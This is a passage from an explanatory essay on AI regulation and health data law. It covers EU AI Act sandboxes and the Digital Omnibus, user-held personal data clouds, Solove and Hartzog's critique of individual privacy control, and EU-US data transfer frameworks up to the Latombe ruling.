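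The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027, according to EPRS's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). It also provides for an EU-level sandbox with priority access for smaller firms and allows more real-world testing outside sandboxes, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide by the trade group ACT. The strict requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and toys.

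The EU thus revised its rules before many of them applied, which looks like dynamic regulation. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the changes with reasons such as late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, rather than results from sandbox tests. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers were responding to evidence about a technology in that case, but the evidence came from widespread use rather than a supervised trial.

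*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, an essay from a project that held a workshop in Hong Kong in 2025, makes a similar argument to the 2018 chapter. It calls for modular rules, real-time monitoring and "institutional memory", arguing that nobody can predict how AI will develop. Corrales Compagnucci and his co-editors argued for a similar approach to quantum technology in 2026.

On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. Under these principles, sandboxes should have procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and guidance on how to collect and analyse the results, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported. The principles take the form of a recommendation, which does not bind any member state. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory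 Sandboxes*, saw the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

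## Health data, individual control and transfers abroad

Once strangers have read a medical record, a regulator cannot undo the disclosure by revising its rules. Much of Corrales Compagnucci's Copenhagen work examines how apps should ask patients for health data, who should hold it and when a hospital may send it to the United States.

### Medical AI and legal design

In the introduction to *AI in eHealth*, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues argue that the GDPR is too abstract to distinguish adequately between medical uses of AI. His work covers two systems that illustrate the problem, CLASSICA's cancer software for surgeons and Facebook's suicide-prevention algorithm, which tries to identify users at risk. If both ran in the EU, the GDPR would apply the same general principles to each, such as having a specific purpose and using no more data than necessary.

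The dangers are different, though. The surgeon mainly needs to know how often the software is wrong, whereas a Facebook user may not know that the company is checking at all. In the book's third chapter, Karen Celedonia, Michael Lowery Wilson and Corrales Compagnucci warn that a false alarm could have severe consequences in places where mental illness still carries a heavy stigma.

The complaint about the GDPR is only partly fair. The law sets stricter conditions for health and genetic data, makes exceptions for scientific research and has a rule on automated decisions. Regulators can add detail, as they did in April 2020 with guidelines on health data in COVID-19 research. The law's broad wording also lets it cover products that its drafters did not foresee.

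In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, the American privacy scholars Solove and Hartzog (2024) criticise the GDPR's duties to assess the impact on privacy and to build data protection into products. They argue that both duties are so vague that companies can meet them with minimal effort.

Legal design, which uses design methods to make legal rights and duties clear and usable, could make the duty to build in data protection more concrete. In the second chapter of *AI in eHealth*, Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick, Haapio, Minssen and Vermeulen apply it to health apps, a market that large platforms with digital rather than medical expertise are entering. They want developers to put legal protections into the screens that patients use, and they offer real-world design patterns as models.

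Suppose a sleep app wants to send a user's heart rate to a research company. Many apps would mention this in a long privacy policy at installation. A better design would ask permission just before the app first shares the data, in one sentence naming the recipient and purpose. "Don't share" would be as prominent as "Share", with neither preselected. Another screen would list everyone who receives the data, with a switch beside each name.

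But the switch only stops future sharing. The research company already has a copy of the earlier data, and the user has to trust the company to delete it.

### The user-held data model

Jurcys, Corrales Compagnucci and Fenwick (2022), in *The Future of International Data Transfers*, try to avoid making that copy. They propose that each person keep a "personal data cloud", which they compare to a Dropbox folder or a digital wallet. It collects data from the person's devices and online accounts and converts them to a common format. Apps run inside this cloud, and their developers see nothing unless the user gives permission, which can be limited to one recipient, purpose or period.

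Their example is Tom, a nurse with an Apple Watch, an Oura ring and Fitbit scales. An app called BetterSleep compares his sleep with his daily activity and suggests better habits. The app does the calculations inside Tom's data store, so its publisher never receives his data.

Tom's hospital also has to check its staff for fatigue and COVID symptoms. It offers them an app, HealthyMind, that reads data from their devices and sends managers a green icon if all is well, or a yellow or red one if some readings are outside the normal range. The paper also describes two versions that give staff more privacy. In one, only Tom sees the result. In the other, the hospital learns that one member of staff had an unusual reading, but not who it was.

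The legal advantage is that if the data never leave Tom's store, nobody exports or imports them, so the GDPR's transfer rules hardly matter. Corrales Compagnucci and his co-authors also expect hackers to have less reason to attack many small stores than one large database. That depends on who runs the stores, because a company that hosts a million of them would still attract hackers.

BetterSleep fits the model well, but HealthyMind less so. The authors reason that HealthyMind needs no data transfer because it generates the report inside Tom's store, yet the hospital still receives the report. A red icon linked to Tom is information about his health, and the transfer rules would apply again if the hospital kept it on an American server. Tom may also find it hard to refuse an app his employer wants him to install.

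Under the proposal, Tom could store his data with Amazon, Google or a local provider and pick the country, but choosing the location doesn't solve everything either. Corrales Compagnucci (2024) notes in *The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* that the US CLOUD Act allows law enforcement, with a warrant or subpoena, to demand data that American technology companies store abroad. A local provider would therefore protect Tom better than an American company's server in Frankfurt.

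Jurcys also has a business interest in the subject, as co-founder of Prifina, whose blog promotes user-held data. He, Fenwick and Minssen developed the idea further with the investor Michael Fertik, without Corrales Compagnucci. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik et al., 2025) argues that the EU's rights to move data between services still favour the companies that hold the data, and that people should have "dominion" over their data instead. It also suggests that a lack of practical tools may be one reason people readily give their data away despite saying they value privacy.

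### Solove and Hartzog's objection

Solove and Hartzog doubt that better tools would help much. In their view, most privacy law follows an "Individual Control Model", which gives people rights over their data and relies on them to use those rights. Corrales Compagnucci, Jurcys, Minssen and Fenwick have written a comment on Solove and Hartzog's article. The University of Copenhagen lists the comment as accepted for publication in March 2026.

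A practical objection to individual control is that people don't have time to manage their data across hundreds of organisations, or enough information to judge the risks. A personal data cloud would help by putting the choices in one place, but it could also add to them. Someone who used 15 apps and had to set a recipient, a purpose and a period for each would have 45 settings to consider.

Solove and Hartzog also think that people who are given control will give it back. They illustrate this with Franz Kafka's characters, who submit to authority even when nobody forces them. Fiction is weak evidence about app users, but they also cite a 2012 study by Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein, who found that technology designed to give people more control led them to reveal more. Solove and Hartzog predict that if people owned their data, companies would persuade them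 to trade their ownership rights "for trinkets".

AI raises a harder problem, because a system can make predictions about one person using data about many others. Suppose a company trains a model on the shifts and sick leave of 10,000 nurses. Tom's hospital enters his shifts, which it already knows, and the model predicts that he will soon burn out. Tom has shared nothing from his watch or ring, so he can't use his personal data cloud to prevent the prediction.

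Solove and Hartzog prefer a "Societal Structure Model", which limits what organisations may do whether or not people consent. They would give powerful companies duties like those of a fiduciary, and they praise the AI Act for restricting some uses outright. Solove has since also proposed liability for reckless design and for algorithms that cause harm, in a paper that Schneier summarised in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026). For Tom, such a law might ban hospitals from using burnout predictions to decide whom to dismiss.

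A reader commenting on Schneier's post objected that limits on data collection work poorly for AI, since a model can infer sensitive facts from apparently harmless data. Regulators would have to check the inferences, which is much harder. Strict limits could also frustrate a patient with a rare disease who wants to share everything with researchers.

Solove and Hartzog are persuasive about inferences, but they do not show that individual control is useless. If BetterSleep never receives Tom's heart rate, it cannot leak or sell that data, whatever other systems infer about him. Individual control and structural rules can also work together, as they do in the GDPR, although Solove and Hartzog think the GDPR's structural rules are too weak.

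Birnhack's *In Defense of Privacy as Control (Properly Understood)* (2026) defends control as the common element in many justifications for privacy, including social and political ones, but says that control does not mean property. Jurcys and his co-authors, by contrast, give users both "full ownership and control". The law could let Tom decide who sees his data without letting him sell that right permanently, which would answer the worry about trinkets better than ownership would.

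### How data may go to the United States

Individual control is especially weak when data go abroad, because few patients can judge another country's surveillance laws. The GDPR therefore restricts transfers instead of relying on patients' judgement. An organisation may send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only on certain grounds. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Otherwise the sender usually needs a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The GDPR also allows narrow exceptions for occasional transfers.

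The United States has had three adequacy arrangements, each limited to companies that certify their own compliance with privacy principles. The first, Safe Harbor, dates from 2000 and was poorly enforced. In a 2008 study, the consultancy Galexia found that only 348 of 1,597 listed organisations met a basic requirement on enforcement and dispute resolution.

In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States, citing Edward Snowden's disclosures about US intelligence programmes. The authority rejected the complaint because Safe Harbor was in force, but an Irish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which struck Safe Harbor down in 2015 because of US surveillance.

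Its replacement, Privacy Shield, added annual reviews and an ombudsman for complaints. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice struck that down too, because US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and proportionate, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. The court upheld the standard clauses, but the sender now has to check in each case whether the other country's law undermines them. If it does, the sender must add "supplementary measures", which the court did not define.

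The Data Privacy Framework of July 2023 is meant to meet both objections. It rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits intelligence agencies to accessing only the data that is necessary and proportionate, and it created a two-tier system for complaints.

A German patient, for example, can complain in German to a German data protection authority without having to prove that an American agency collected any data. The complaint first goes to a civil liberties officer inside the US intelligence community. If the patient disagrees with the outcome, the Data Protection Review Court can investigate and order an agency to delete data. Its members come from outside the government, and a special advocate represents the patient's interests. Initially, the patient learns only that the review either found no violation or remedied one.

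### One hospital's data

If the hospital in Hamburg wants an American company to analyse its patients' heart scans, it first needs a legal ground under the GDPR for using and sharing health data. It can send only what the analysis requires, so it must leave out the patients' names if the company doesn't need them.

The hospital then checks whether the company is on the US Department of Commerce's list of participants. Under Safe Harbor, EU data protection authorities advised organisations to ask for evidence as well, and this still makes sense because companies certify themselves. If the certification is valid, the hospital needs no additional transfer safeguard.

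The hospital should still ask what else the company plans to do with the scans. If the company wants to use them for a different purpose, such as developing a product for insurers, each patient must opt in. If the company passes the scans to a subcontractor, a contract must limit their use and require the same level of protection. The hospital cannot rely on American health privacy law to fill any gaps. The main federal statute, HIPAA, applies only to certain organisations, and the United States had no comprehensive data protection law when Corrales Compagnucci wrote his 2024 paper.

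If the company is not on the list, the hospital will probably use the standard clauses. It must then assess, with the company's help, whether American authorities could obtain the scans in ways that EU law does not allow. If so, it must find a way to prevent this or not send the scans. It must also repeat the assessment when the law changes. Jurcys and his co-authors argue that many firms lack the resources for such assessments, particularly in cloud services with hundreds or thousands of recipients abroad.

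Encryption is an obvious supplementary measure, but a company normally has to decrypt a scan to analyse it. Homomorphic encryption, which Corrales Compagnucci and several co-authors examined in 2019, allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The hospital could then keep the only key in Hamburg, so an American agency that obtained the scans could not read them. But the method is much slower than ordinary computing, so it may not suit large medical images.

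### The 2024 warning and *Latombe*

Corrales Compagnucci wrote the 2024 paper for the book *International Transfers of Health Data*. He welcomed the framework because it could simplify transatlantic research, but he doubted that it would survive a "Schrems III" legal challenge. He compared the series of agreements to the Ouroboros, the mythical serpent that eats its own tail.

He drew on several critics. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg questioned whether an executive order could provide the necessary safeguards without legislation. It also doubted that the new review court, which is part of the executive branch under the Attorney General, was independent. Schrems's organisation, noyb, argued that the framework largely copied Privacy Shield and left the main surveillance law unchanged.

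Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament suing as a private citizen, brought the first real challenge to the framework. In October 2023 the EU's General Court refused to suspend the framework while it considered the case, because he had not shown that he would suffer serious and irreparable harm. It dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. Corrales Compagnucci published a six-page note on the ruling, *The EU–US Data Privacy Framework Upheld at First Instance*, in April 2026.

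The General Court rejected two of the main criticisms that he had reported in 2024. It did not accept that the review court lacked independence, according to IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. It also found nothing in *Schrems II* that required an independent authority to approve bulk collection in advance, according to PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case*. The court pointed to oversight by inspectors general, congressional committees and other bodies. It concluded that American protection was "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*.

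This weakens his warning but does not refute it. The Court of Justice, which ranks above the General Court and struck down both earlier arrangements, may disagree. The General Court also judged the framework on the facts and law of 2023. A later president can change or revoke an executive order without Congress, so the concern about the lack of legislation remains serious. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025) made a similar point on the day of the ruling, citing the Trump administration's use of executive orders.

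Latombe had two months to appeal to the Court of Justice, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Court Upholds the Validity of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). A national court can also refer a dispute about a particular transfer to the Court of Justice, as the Irish court did for Schrems. The Hamburg hospital would be wise to have standard clauses and an assessment ready in case the Court strikes down the framework. Facebook and other companies had to switch to such clauses when the Court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015.
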